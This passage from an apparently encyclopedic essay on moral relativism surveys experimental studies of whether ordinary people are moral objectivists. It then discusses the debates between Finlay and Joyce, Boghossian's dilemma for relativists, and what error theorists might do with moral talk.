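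Disagreement can even be evidence against realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, revised 2026) cites the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who argued that nothing is good or bad by nature because one person thinks a thing is bad and another thinks it is good. Relativists who argue this way must be able to say that the two people really disagree.

The objection is strong against the claim that "wrong" simply means "wrong by my standards". It is weaker against views that add a conflict of attitudes, though contextualists must still say that people are often mistaken about whether they contradict each other. The objection does not show that absolute moral facts exist. A relativist could accept that Ann and Bo both mean to say something absolute and still hold that only relative moral facts exist, but would then have to explain why we should count any of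 their moral claims as true.

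## What studies show about how ordinary people use moral words

Whether people like Ann mean to say something absolute is partly a psychological question, but until recently most philosophers answered it without surveying ordinary speakers. Mackie's and Joyce's arguments depend on the answer being yes, because they claim that ordinary speakers assume an authority that does not exist. Finlay also appeals to everyday practice, but he thinks ordinary speakers make no such assumption.

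Some realists agree with Mackie that morality seems to ordinary people to be a realm of objective truths, but they use this claim to defend realism. They argue that we should believe morality is as it seems unless we have a good reason not to. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, call this the presumptive argument and quote the philosopher David McNaughton, who thinks there is "a presumption that things are the way we experience them as being". If most people turned out to be relativists, this argument would fail, and error theorists such as Mackie would be accusing people of a mistake they do not make.

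### Can both of them be right?

Most of the experiments use a version of the same test. Researchers describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask participants whether both could be right. They count participants who say at least one person must be mistaken as objectivists about that question, and those who say both could be right as relativists, or at least as non-objectivists.

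"Objectivist" is a loose label here, because someone who thought wrongness depended on Caesar's disapproval would also say that Ann and Bo can't both be right.

In 2004, the philosopher Shaun Nichols told participants about John, who says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who says it is not. Participants could side with John, side with Fred, or answer that different cultures believe different things and there is no absolute truth about it. *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, reports that about 78% sided with John or Fred.

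But a relativist could side with Fred too. On MacFarlane's theory, people whose own standards forbid hitting should say that Fred is right and John is wrong. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, argues that this study doesn't show that ordinary people are realists, and neither do the other early studies that seemed to.

In the first experiment in Goodwin and Darley's *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), 50 Princeton undergraduates rated how far they agreed with 26 statements and marked each one as true, false or an opinion. The statements concerned facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), morality (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad), social conventions (such as not wearing pyjamas to a seminar) and taste (such as whether Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The experimenters then picked five statements each student felt strongly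 about and told the student that someone else had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was, or that the student might be mistaken.

An answer counted as fully objectivist if the student marked the statement true or false and thought the other person was surely mistaken. By this measure, the students treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific facts and clearly more objective than conventions and tastes. Sarkissian and colleagues report that in the moral cases 70% thought the other person had to be mistaken. Students who based their morality on God tended to be more objectivist, as did those who thought society could not survive without certain moral beliefs. Goodwin and Darley had not expected the second result.

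According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are more likely to give objectivist answers about robbery than about abortion. They also tend to be more objectivist about an issue when they hold their view strongly and think most people share it.

Perhaps some participants did not regard abortion as a moral issue. To check this, Wright, Grandjean and McWhite (2013) let participants decide which issues were moral. Participants were still more objectivist about some of the issues they considered moral than about others. Many researchers concluded that ordinary people are metaethical pluralists, meaning objectivists about some moral issues and relativists about others.

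The pattern also appears outside the United States. The philosopher James Beebe and his colleagues gave similar questions to people in China, Poland and Ecuador, and report very similar patterns of answers in all three countries in *Moral objectivism in cross cultural perspective* (2015). Answers varied with strength of opinion, agreement within society and age. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports that younger participants were less objectivist about morality than older ones. But in a 2004 study by Wainryb and colleagues, every five- and seven-year-old thought that only one of two girls could be right about whether it is okay to hit and kick other children.

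### A tribesman and an alien

Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that people seemed objectivist about morality because they imagined that both sides of a moral disagreement came from their own culture. Similarly, if one person says that January is a winter month and another says that it is not, most Americans will assume that one of them is wrong, but they may change their minds on learning that the second person is Australian.

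In one study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. A classmate thinks these acts are wrong, but a second judge thinks they are permissible. For some students, the second judge was an ordinary student named Sam. For others, it was a member of an imaginary Amazonian warrior tribe, or an alien who cares only about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the tribesman and 3.2 for the alien.

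Further studies ruled out some simple explanations:

- The same pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore, so it was not just American reluctance to criticise other cultures.
- Another 61 students considered all three judges side by side and still gave different answers about them. They apparently did not think that the difference was a slip.
- When the researchers varied whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian, this made little difference, whereas the identity of the judge still mattered a great deal. If these people were relativists, they were closer to appraiser relativism than to agent relativism.
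- People were not relativists about everything. When the tribesman thought that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, or that pasta grows on trees, the average was 5.5. It was 3.3 when he disagreed about moral cases, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday.

In the last study, students tended to deny that either the tribesman's or the classmate's moral belief had to be incorrect. But they leaned towards thinking that at least one of the two had no good reason for their belief. Sarkissian and colleagues take this to show that people distinguish truth from justification. This combination is odd for a relativist, though, because if a belief is correct by the tribesman's standards, he would seem to have good reason, by those standards, to hold it.

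Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suggest instead that participants may have assumed the tribesman and the alien had misunderstood what happened. For example, the tribesman might think the victim had consented to being stabbed as part of a ritual, in which case he and the classmate are not judging the same act.

Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got similar results, then asked what the participants had assumed. Participants were much less confident that the alien understood that people don't want to be killed or stabbed. Those who assumed the second judge did understand this gave more objectivist answers. After allowing for these assumptions, participants were still less objectivist about the tribesman and the alien, so the assumptions may not fully explain the results.

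The researchers then rewrote the stories for 244 new participants so that the child was healthy and the passer-by was innocent and stabbed against his will. The second judge now thought the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants could answer that only the American who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter. The table compares the results.

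| Second judge | Sarkissian and colleagues: average agreement that one must be wrong | Sousa and colleagues, repeat: average agreement | Sousa and colleagues, rewritten: only the one who condemns the act is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow American | 5.4 | 5.8 | 82% |
| Tribesman | 4.4 | 4.9 | 74% |
| Alien | 3.2 | 4.3 | 53% |

The alien still made a difference, but participants had read that these aliens feel no pleasure or pain, so they may have doubted that an alien could understand what was bad about stabbing someone. In another study, Sousa and colleagues varied the alien's capacity to understand and again found high rates of objectivism. They conclude that people regard harming someone as objectively wrong when they think it is unjust. Torturing prisoners for fun is clearly such a case, so most people would probably say that Ann is right and Bo is not, even if Bo came from a remote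 tribe.

### What people think the question is

Participants in all these studies may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. As a check, Goodwin and Darley had asked their participants to explain why another person disagreed with them, and had excluded only 7 of 102 participants for misinterpreting the disagreement. When Bush and Moss (2020) reviewed these explanations in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, they found that only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, while 44% attributed it to something else and 15% were unclear.

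Many participants thought the other person must have been imagining special circumstances. One suggested that someone who did not condemn a bank robbery probably had in mind one driven by extreme circumstances. An absolutist can agree that robbing a bank might be permissible in an emergency. Goodwin and Darley had asked people to interpret the statements in a normal way, but apparently this did not prevent such readings.

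Others seem to confuse truth with certainty. Beebe asked people about a disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. In the United States, 45% said that both sides could be correct, and the figures were similar in China (53%), Poland (48%) and Ecuador (53%). These people probably meant that either side might turn out to be right, since nobody knows, rather than that the truth about what Caesar drank is relative. Only 8% said that both sides could be correct about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles, which is easy to look up.

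People seem more relativist about abortion than about robbery, but they may say that "both could be right" about abortion just to avoid taking sides, because they are unsure or know that many thoughtful people disagree.

Asking people directly whether there is an "objective" truth works no better. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. One of the two researchers judged that three answers matched the philosophical meaning, and the other judged that none did. About 40% of participants took "objective" to mean something close to its opposite. One participant explained the word as meaning that people disagree about what is moral.

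Bush and Moss conclude that these studies may provide very little evidence about whether people are objectivists or relativists. Repeating the studies doesn't help, because people can misunderstand a question in the same way every time. If Bush and Moss are right, the similar answers from China, Poland and Ecuador could come from similar misunderstandings.

### Explaining the question first

Pölzler and Wright tried to solve this problem by explaining to participants the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality, then testing whether they had understood. They surveyed 172 people and excluded 55 who failed the comprehension checks, rushed through the survey or gave worthless explanations. The remaining 117 were American students and online workers.

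Pölzler and Wright also changed the standard test. Earlier studies had counted people as objectivists if they said that two people from the same culture who disagree can't both be right, but a cultural relativist would say this as well as a realist. Pölzler and Wright therefore asked anyone who gave this answer about a second case, in which the two people came from different cultures and each held the majority view of their own culture.

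Participants gave anti-realist answers (those that deny objective moral truths) 77% of the time on questions about morality in general and 89% of the time on questions about particular moral claims. Half consistently gave anti-realist answers, and none consistently gave realist ones. When the researchers scored the claims the old way, without the second case, the share of realist answers rose from 11% to 40%, so the change in the test explains much of the difference from earlier results.

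There are reasons for caution. Most questions offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, although in a separate study people mostly chose realist answers about scientific statements. None of the moral claims was about murder or rape, where people might be more objectivist. Only 2% of the answers about racial discrimination in hiring were realist, yet in earlier studies many people thought that only one side could be right about racial discrimination. These groups are unlikely to have used the word "wrong" so differently, so at least one of the tests is probably measuring something other than what people mean by it.

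The participants also did not stick to one anti-realist view. Four of the tasks asked about morality in general. People had to choose a theory, say what morality is most like (such as science, social convention or taste), choose a metaphor for moral facts (such as discoveries or inventions) and interpret a disagreement. The answers that favoured the three most relevant positions were:

| Position | Theory | Comparison | Metaphor | Disagreement |
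|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, including versions based on God | 32% | 21% | 24% | 14% |
| Truth depends on the culture | 27% | 46% | 53% | 19% |
| Truth depends on the individual | 7% | 28% | 19% | 47% |

Only 18 of the 117 people favoured the same position in all four tasks. Pölzler and Wright suggest that many people think moral truth depends partly on their own beliefs and partly on their culture's. But the results also fit Bush and Moss's suspicion that people have no settled view. Someone who has never thought about the question may favour one answer when it mentions culture and another when it mentions individuals.

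Teaching people about the question may make their answers clearer, but it may also create the views that researchers hope to find. Bush and Moss point out that such studies show what people would think if they began to study philosophy, rather than what they already think. Pölzler and Wright accept that ordinary people may have no definite view before they reflect, and argue that researchers may therefore have to prompt some reflection.

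### Answers as signals of tolerance

People who say that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right may be trying to show that they will not be hostile to those who disagree. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, tested whether others interpret such answers this way. In their first study, 210 American adults read an answer supposedly given by a man named John. Some read that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer can be correct. Others read that each person can be correct by their own moral standards.

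People thought that John, a relativist, was more tolerant and empathic than an objectivist, had a better character and would make a better friend or colleague. In a second study, people also rated objectivists as more serious about morality. In a third study, which used particular moral issues, the ratings depended on whether the person being rated shared the participant's opinion. This may be because people like an ally to be firm and an opponent to be flexible.

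Moss and colleagues think this could explain why people give different answers about different issues. Earlier research had found that people become more objectivist about an issue when they learn that most others agree about it, and that they are less objectivist after cooperating with someone than after competing. Neither should affect whether there is an objective truth about the issue, but both could affect whether someone wants to seem tolerant.

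The evidence that people choose their answers for this reason is weaker. Participants changed their answers when the researchers asked how they would respond to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But when the researchers only told participants that such a person would evaluate them, it made no difference. Perhaps the participants did not care what this person thought, or perhaps concern for reputation influences people's answers less than the theory suggests.

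### From answers to meanings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a June 2026 revision, describes ordinary people's views as "rather complex". Some researchers think most people are relativists, while Sousa and colleagues think people are objectivists about unjust harm. Even if psychologists settled this, showing what moral words mean would take a further argument.

In an online discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), one commenter argued that if ordinary people grasp the meanings of their words, we can study those meanings by studying people's judgments. But people can use a word well and still have a false theory about it. People who believed the Earth was absolutely at rest could still tell whether a cart was moving. People may also be unable to explain how they use a word. Most English speakers know when to say "the" or "a", but few could state the rule.

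For this reason, asking people for a theory, such as whether moral facts are more like discoveries or inventions, is a poor way to find out what "wrong" means. Asking whether Ann and Bo could both be right is better, because people then have to apply the words "right" and "mistaken" to particular claims. Observing real arguments might be better still, to see whether people call each other's claims false, or withdraw a claim when they learn that the other person has different standards.

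David Brink, a defender of moral realism, says that his appeal to common sense concerns what moral thought and practice presuppose, and is not "a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". Hopster's *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* points out that current research methods do not directly address traditional metaethical questions. Realists can use this reply to defend their view against the surveys, but they then need other evidence about what moral practice presupposes, and cannot simply assert that everyone is a realist deep down.

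The studies count more directly against the presumptive argument than against a theory of meaning, because that argument starts from how morality seems to people. If morality seems objective to some and relative to others, or if most people have no definite impression, the presumption has little support. Realists could still appeal to the strong agreement that acts like the stabbing are wrong, but people can agree on that without agreeing on what makes those acts wrong.

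Variation also makes it harder to defend a single theory of what everyone means. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* explores the possibility that words such as "right" and "wrong" express different contents on different occasions. If so, Ann might make an absolute claim about torture and a relative one about a local custom, and an error theory could be correct about the first but not the second.

However, the studies mostly don't test Joyce's version of error theory. He thinks that when Ann calls Bo's action "wrong", she implies that Bo has a reason to stop, whatever Bo wants, and someone could deny that Ann and Bo are both right without accepting that. To test Joyce's claim, researchers would have to ask people whether Ann should take back the word "wrong" if she learned that nothing Bo cares about gives him a reason to stop.

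## Relativism or error theory, if nothing is absolutely good

Suppose that nothing Bo cares about counts against torturing prisoners. Mackie, Joyce, Harman and Finlay would all say that he has no real reason to stop, because nothing binds people regardless of what they care about. They also agree that the prisoners suffer, that Ann hates what Bo does, and that her country's rules forbid it. Finlay says he and the error theorists have basically the same view of what the world contains, and disagree only about whether this is enough to make some moral claims true. Harman and Finlay think it is, and Joyce thinks it is not.

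### Seven habits of speech

Joyce's master argument requires that moral claims imply reasons that hold whatever people want. Finlay, a former error theorist, lists seven habits of ordinary speakers that might show this, but he thinks a relational view can explain each at least as well.

| What people do | Relational explanation |
|---|---|
| When they reflect on morality, many say it is not relative. | People can be wrong about their own concepts, many say the opposite, and claiming to speak for an absolute standard is a good way to persuade others. |
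| They say "You ought to respect your elders", with no "if you want" or "according to". | Speakers leave out what their listeners already take for granted. |
| They condemn Caligula and the Nazis without asking what those people wanted. | The verdict is relative to the ends of the people judging, not of the people they judge. |
| They make moral claims to people who do not share their standards. | They usually hope that some shared concern remains. Otherwise they are demanding that the listener adopt their standard. |
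| They seem to expect these claims to have an effect. | A demand can influence someone without giving that person a reason. |
| People with different basic standards argue as if about one subject. | Such disputes are rare, and what drives them is a conflict of attitudes. |
| They blame wrongdoers whatever the wrongdoers cared about. | Blame is a response to bad character, which people judge by what matters to them. |

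Joyce relies heavily on the third habit. He thinks it shows that our condemnation of Caligula is not relative. Finlay replies that it shows only that our condemnation is not relative to Caligula's aims. We can agree that an apple is bad without thinking that the apple has a reason to change. Joyce objects that it makes little sense to tell someone, "You won't pursue X because I don't like X." Finlay accepts this if X is chocolate. But a passenger in a lifeboat can sensibly say, "Don't rock the boat, because I don't like it," and in moral matters other people's behaviour affects us in much the same way. We also insist on morality more than on etiquette or chess, but Finlay thinks this is because we care more about, for example, children's welfare than about table manners.

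Joyce's argument from blame is harder to answer. He thinks that blaming someone means judging that they ignored reasons that had authority over them. Finlay points out that we do not usually blame people for ignoring good reasons to look after themselves, so blame must involve more than this. Perhaps we blame people when their acts show that they do not respond to things that matter to us. This would explain why we excuse animals and people who could not have known what they were doing. It explains cold condemnation better than it explains Margaret's anger at Henry Wilcox, because she demands that he see what he has done. But even if we do assume an authority that nobody has when we blame someone, an act might still be wrong when nobody deserves blame for it. Finlay has some sympathy for an error theory about blame alone.

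Finlay also imagines a small tribe whose members all accept the same code and treat outsiders as enemies or aliens. They would argue about what the code requires, and some would knowingly break it, but they would never make moral claims to anyone who rejected it. Their moral talk would sound the same whether or not they thought the code had absolute authority. He thinks most moral talk in modern societies is like this too, because people usually talk to others who share their basic values.

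### Water, witches and ships

Finlay argues that even if Joyce is right that everyone assumes morality has absolute authority, moral claims could still be true. Until the chemist Antoine Lavoisier showed otherwise, nearly everyone thought water was an element. They were wrong, but someone who said there was water in the well could still be right. In contrast, someone who said there was a witch in the village was always wrong. So a false assumption makes claims untrue in some cases but not in others, and we need to know which kind of case morality is.

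Joyce's test is to ask what the point of using a word is. He thinks the whole point of calling people witches was to pick out women with supernatural powers, whereas people used "water" for a substance they believed had a common make-up, whatever that turned out to be. People also used "moving" for changes of position over time, so they could give up absolute motion and go on talking about motion much as before. Joyce thinks they could not do the same with morality, because moral concepts without absolute authority "could not so effectively play the social roles to which we put morality".

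Finlay replies that leaving the standard unsaid already lets people press their demands on each other, so moral talk can influence behaviour without absolute authority. He also points out that Joyce himself recommends keeping moral talk as a useful fiction. If moral talk would still be useful when nobody believed in absolute authority, that authority cannot be the whole point of it. Joyce could answer that the fiction is useful only because people imagine that morality has this authority. This answer has some force, but it makes the argument depend on the psychological question of whether people who stopped imagining absolute authority would keep their promises less often.

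Finlay's own test is what people require before they apply a word. Villagers might call a woman a witch because she has a wart, a black hat and sick enemies, but they would take the word back if they became convinced that she had no powers. An ancient sailor watching one ship at anchor and another adrift might say that only the second has moved. He may believe that motion is absolute, but he judges by a change of position relative to something else, and Finlay finds it preposterous to call his remark false. Similarly, Finlay thinks people call an act wrong when they think it violates certain standards or frustrates certain ends, whatever theory they hold about wrongness.

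The test for morality is whether people would take back the word "wrong" if they became convinced that a murderer had no real reason not to kill. Finlay thinks they would not, since we can make sense of a perfectly rational villain. Harman's students provide some evidence against this. When he reminded them that the invulnerable Martians had no reason not to harm us, some withdrew their claim that it would be wrong of the Martians to do so. Others did not, and "wrong of them" may suggest a reason more strongly than plain "wrong" does.

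### The judge at Nuremberg

Joyce replied that Finlay's objection missed his argument, which was about imperatives that depend neither on desires nor on institutions and did not require him to reject relativism. In his rejoinder, Finlay pointed out that they both accept hypothetical and institutional imperatives, and reject only an "ought" that is relative to nothing. If Ann's claim is an institutional imperative, like a rule of etiquette, it contains no error. Joyce therefore has to show that moral claims are not relational in this way, and Finlay seems to be right that his objection addresses Joyce's argument.

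Joyce's best objection to relativism is that people would have been appalled if a judge at the Nuremberg trials had begun his condemnation of the Nazis with "According to our standards". He thinks a relativist directs our attention to our own feelings when it should be on what the Nazis did.

Finlay agrees that this judge says too little. By mentioning whose standards he is applying, the judge gives up the demand that everyone respect them. But Finlay denies that a relational claim has to be about "our" standards. If the relevant end is human wellbeing, the judge's concern for wellbeing explains why he chooses that end, but his claim is about what the Nazis did to it. He can truly say that their acts were wrong whatever anyone's moral standards are, because they would have damaged human wellbeing even if everyone had approved.

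This answers the charge that relativists are always talking about themselves. But a defendant who cared nothing for human wellbeing could agree with every word, and the judge probably wanted to say something the defendant could not dismiss. Finlay thinks people are most likely to want more authority than the world provides when they condemn terrible crimes to the criminals' faces, and that some of these claims may contain an error. Joyce's error theory requires the same error in everyday claims too, such as the claim that it was wrong to break a promise to a friend.

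Finlay and Joyce also disagree about the evidence people use to make moral judgements. Finlay had argued that error theorists must think ordinary people notice real, relational facts and then infer an imaginary absolute wrongness from them, which seems uncharitable. Joyce asked why people could not infer wrongness directly from suffering and selfish motives, as witch-hunters inferred witchcraft from suspicious behaviour. Finlay replies that something must connect such varied evidence. A ship's wake and a fading sound are both signs of motion because each shows that something is moving relative to something else. Similarly, he argues, hurting a child and signing an order that authorises torture have little in common except their relation to ends we care about, such as preventing suffering.

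This is good evidence that relational facts guide people's moral judgments, but people may still be claiming something more. Ancient Greeks who heard thunder and concluded that Zeus was angry were responding to something real, and thunderstorms have much more in common with one another than the supposed signs of witchcraft do, but the conclusion was false.

### Relativity in physics

Harman also relies on the comparison with motion. He counts absolutists' claims as true relative to a framework because absolutists about motion respond to relative motion, and moral absolutists to relative wrongness, whether they realise it or not. Elsewhere he calls it mean-spirited to accuse earlier generations of being wrong every time they said something moved.

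Boghossian, in *What is Relativism?*, rejects this appeal to charity. When our ancestors said that the soul leaves the body at death, they meant that a non-physical substance departs, so it would be absurd to make their claim true by interpreting it to mean that the person loses consciousness. Harman also has to accuse the speakers he interprets of some error, because on his view they did not know what would make their own claims true. Boghossian thinks that "The Earth moves", as people meant it before Galileo, was strictly untrue. On his account, physicists discovered that nothing has the property of simply moving, so people should replace the old claims with claims about motion relative to something.

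If so, the sailor's remark about the ships was also untrue, though he had a good reason to make it. This is harder to believe than Finlay's account. But Boghossian's version raises a useful question. If physicists replaced the old claims with new ones, why do we say they discovered that motion is relative, and not that there is no motion?

In *The Maze of Moral Relativism*, Boghossian (2011) compares two other discoveries. One is Albert Einstein's discovery that there is no absolute simultaneity. Suppose a passenger in the middle of a moving railway carriage sends light towards both ends. Relative to the carriage, the light reaches both ends at the same time, but relative to the platform it reaches the back first, because the back is moving towards the light. Neither frame of reference is the right one. We still talk about simultaneity, because simultaneity relative to a frame plays much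 the same role in physics that absolute simultaneity was supposed to play.

When people stopped believing in witches, nobody proposed that women are witches relative to a belief system. That a woman was a witch according to the beliefs of seventeenth-century Salem is a fact about what people there believed, and it doesn't make her a witch. Boghossian thinks that "wrong relative to a moral code" is similar. Someone who eats steak every night can accept that Hindu morality forbids beef, because this only describes a code, whereas "Eating beef is wrong" is a claim about how people ought to live.

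### Boghossian's dilemma

He develops this into a dilemma in *Relativism about Morality*. A relativist has to say what right and wrong are relative to, and Boghossian considers two answers:

- **Moral codes.** Acts are right or wrong only relative to some code, and no code is better than any other. He calls this thoroughgoing relativism. It avoids absolute moral facts, but only by replacing moral claims with descriptions of codes, so it amounts to nihilism.
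- **Circumstances.** What people ought to do depends on their situation, which may include local customs. He calls this absolutist relativism. It keeps real moral claims, but it also keeps an absolute rule that says which circumstances call for which acts.

Table manners illustrate the second answer. A guest at Buckingham Palace ought not to slurp noodles, but a guest in Xian ought to, because hosts there take slurping as a sign of enjoyment. Boghossian thinks both cases follow from one absolute rule, that we ought not to offend our hosts, other things being equal. A relativist could try to model all of morality on this rule. But someone who accepts one absolute rule can no longer object that such rules are too strange to exist or that nobody could know them. Ordinary moral reasoning then suggests there are many more, since the wrongness of abusing children for fun, unlike that of slurping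 noodles, doesn't depend on local custom.

The point about circumstances is right, but the account of etiquette is doubtful. Even if Foot's guest sees no reason to follow etiquette, "That's rude" can still guide people who care about not offending their hosts. Similarly, no absolute rule requires anyone to play chess, but "You can't move a rook diagonally" still guides players. Claims that are relative to a code can therefore guide people who accept the code. A thoroughgoing relativist will say that moral claims work the same way.

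Ann could reply that torture is wrong relative to a code that she accepts. Boghossian anticipates this reply in *What is Relativism?* and asks how she could accept the code. If it consists of claims such as "Torture is wrong", and no such claim is absolutely true, then she has to accept claims that she believes are false. She might say instead that the claims are incomplete, as *Foundations for Moral Relativism* suggests when it compares "wrong" with "tall". But if only a code can complete them, she needs another code to complete the first, and so on.

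This difficulty disappears if a code is not a set of claims. It might be a set of commands, such as "Don't torture". Boghossian objects that commands cannot express permissions, and that it is unclear what would make them moral rather than, say, prudential. A better answer is that a code is a practice. Harman compares morality with football, where whether a tackle deserves a penalty depends on which version people are playing, and where taking part mostly means being disposed to act in certain ways. In 2022, while defending Harman against a different criticism in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, Boghossian himself described how a group could set up a moral norm without words. Its members could punish those who do a certain thing, teach children not to do it and encourage anger at people who do. Such a code contains no false or unfinished claims for Ann to believe.

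Finlay's view seems to offer another way to avoid both sides of the dilemma. Boghossian says that relativising witches fails because it turns a claim about the world into a claim about what some people think. But "Torture is bad relative to the prisoners' wellbeing" is about what happens to the prisoners, not about anyone's code. It also does not rest on an absolute rule that everyone ought to promote wellbeing.

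Boghossian can still object that Bo could accept this claim and be unmoved, but Bo could also accept that torture is absolutely wrong and be unmoved. A realist would say that Bo was then ignoring a reason, whereas Finlay would not. So the objection shows that relational claims lack authority over people who do not care, which relativists had already accepted, but it does not show that these claims are useless for guiding action.

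### The same problem for relative truth

MacFarlane's theory does not change what Ann says. She says that torture is wrong, with no mention of a code, and only the truth of her claim is relative. Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, argues that this is unstable. Applied to Ann and Bo, his argument begins like this:

1. Ann's claim is true by her standards, so she can call it true and call Bo's denial false.
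2. Anyone who believes something false has made a mistake, so she must think that Bo is mistaken.
3. Bo has reasoned correctly from his own standards, so she must think that those standards are mistaken.
4. She must think the same of any other standard that permits torture. So she seems to believe that there is one correct answer for everybody, which does not sound like relativism.

She could avoid the second step by saying that people believe correctly when their beliefs are true by their own standards. Then Bo has made no mistake. But Boghossian thinks that she and Bo would no longer disagree, any more than someone who says "It is morning" in the morning disagrees with someone who says "It is afternoon" later that day. Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, also argues that this newer form of moral relativism is still open to its critics' objections.

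A truth relativist can accept all four steps and add that Ann takes each of them by her own standards. Bo could go through the same steps and conclude that Ann's standards are mistaken. The argument doesn't require either of them to say that one standard is correct no matter who assesses it. This reply seems to avoid contradiction, but Ann then talks exactly as a realist would, and only her views about truth show that she is a relativist.

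Boghossian's dilemma is meant to show that people who want to go on making moral judgments must accept some absolute moral facts, and an error theorist can agree. He also argues that anyone who argues against all absolute norms is claiming that we ought to believe the conclusion because of the evidence, and so relies on an absolute norm about belief. Olson would reply that when he argues for error theory, he is only reporting what the usual standards of inquiry favour.

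### Is it a dispute about a word?

Error theorists and relativists agree about so much that they may just be using "true" or "wrong" differently. Harman comes close to saying this in reply to a critic named Riva. Suppose a guest at a party says, "The man drinking the martini is a philosopher." The man is a philosopher, but his glass contains only water. The remark is not strictly true, though simply calling it false would be misleading. Riva asks why we should not say the same about the moral claims of people who believe in absolute wrongness. Harman suggests that the two sides could agree on two labels. The first would never apply to an absolutist's moral claim, and the second would apply to any claim that was correct relative to the speaker's framework. The two sides would then disagree only about which label means "true".

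David Lewis says that Mackie is right about values only if we speak strictly. Greek philosophers used "atom" for something that nobody could divide, and physicists kept the name after they had split one. We could likewise use "value" for whatever comes closest to deserving the name, which for Lewis is what we are disposed to value. He says it is "mainly a matter of temperament" whether we announce that philosophy has uncovered a terrible secret or carry on as before.

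This seems right if there is no fact about how close is close enough. But not every such choice is verbal. Someone who says that there are witches because some women have sick enemies is mistaken, not just speaking loosely. Joyce thinks that morality without absolute authority is as far from real morality as a woman without magical powers is from a witch. Lewis thinks it is much closer, and Finlay gives him some support by explaining many ordinary uses of moral words without appealing to absolute authority.

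Don Loeb's *Moral Incoherentism* (2008) raises a different possibility, that ordinary people treat morality both as objective and as not objective, and that both habits are so central that without either one people would no longer be talking about morality. "Wrong" would then be contradictory, like "round square", and nothing could be wrong. Loeb thinks that only careful study of how people talk and think could settle this. The surveys suggest that people are inconsistent, but they do not show that both habits are essential. If people would readily give up one habit when someone pointed out the conflict, their moral words could still refer to something.

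Luke Muehlhauser's *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, also starts from the variety of things people mean by moral words, but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Two people arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it can stop once one explains that he means vibrations in the air and the other that she means an experience. Muehlhauser recommends asking what people mean by "wrong" in the same way. Suppose Ann tells Bo, who tortures prisoners, that torture is wrong. If she means that torture harms the prisoners, her claim is true. If she means that Bo has a reason to stop regardless of what he cares about, her claim is false if nobody has such reasons. On his view, there is no further question about which theory of "wrong" is correct for everyone. He adds that people often cannot say what they mean, so philosophers should also help them work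 out what lies behind their moral judgments.

This is a sensible way to find out whether a particular claim is true, and it explains how Finlay could be right about most speakers and Joyce about some. But it settles less between Ann and Bo than between the people arguing about the tree, who have nothing left to argue about once they have defined their terms. Ann and Bo could define their terms perfectly, agree on every fact, and still be in conflict over what happens to the prisoners.

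### What to do with moral talk

If moral claims are untrue, people still have to decide whether to go on making them. Philosophers call this the "Now What?" problem (Morris 2025, *Richard Joyce, Morality*). *Limited Revisionism and Error Theory* lists the three options that Joyce considered in 2001: abolishing moral talk, keeping our false moral beliefs, or treating morality as a fiction. It argues for a fourth option, which is to change the meaning of moral words slightly.

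Abolitionists think Ann should stop calling things wrong. Ian Hinckfuss argued that moral talk helps elites stay in power. Richard Garner argued that it makes conflicts harder to settle, because people who think morality is on their side are less willing to compromise. Ann could still say that torture is agony for the prisoners, that she hates it and that she will try to stop it, but she would lose a short way of asking other people to join her.

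Conservationists such as Olson think she should keep her moral beliefs in everyday life and reject them only when she is doing philosophy. This changes her behaviour least. But she would have to believe something that she also thinks is false, and the two attitudes may be hard to keep apart. If Bo challenged her to explain why he should care, an everyday argument would quickly become a philosophical one.

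Joyce's solution is fictionalism, which he still defends in *Morality: From Error to Fiction*. Ann would go on saying and thinking that torture is wrong without believing it, much as people become absorbed in a novel. *The Myth of Morality* compares this to someone who wants to get fit and tells himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups every day. He knows that missing a few would do no harm, but if he dwelt on that, he would soon stop doing them. Joyce thinks that moral thoughts could protect people from temptation in the same way. The method helps only people who already want the result, so it could strengthen Ann's resolve but would give Bo no motive to pretend. It might also fail if a strong temptation reminded Ann that she was pretending.

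Reformers would keep the word "wrong" but stop implying that it has authority over everyone. Ann might then use it to mean that an act damages people's wellbeing. This is very close to relativism, and it has the form Boghossian gives to relativism about motion, on which the old claims were untrue and people should replace them with relational ones. Reformers differ from relativists like Finlay mainly about what Ann's earlier claims meant. Finlay thinks her claims were relational all along, whereas reformers think they became relational when she changed what she meant.

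| Position | Does Ann still say that torture is wrong? | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Yes | Yes, as a claim relative to a standard or end |
| Abolitionism | No | No |
| Conservationism | Yes | Yes in everyday life, but not when she does philosophy |
| Fictionalism | Yes | No |
| Reform | Yes, with a new meaning | Yes, in the new sense |

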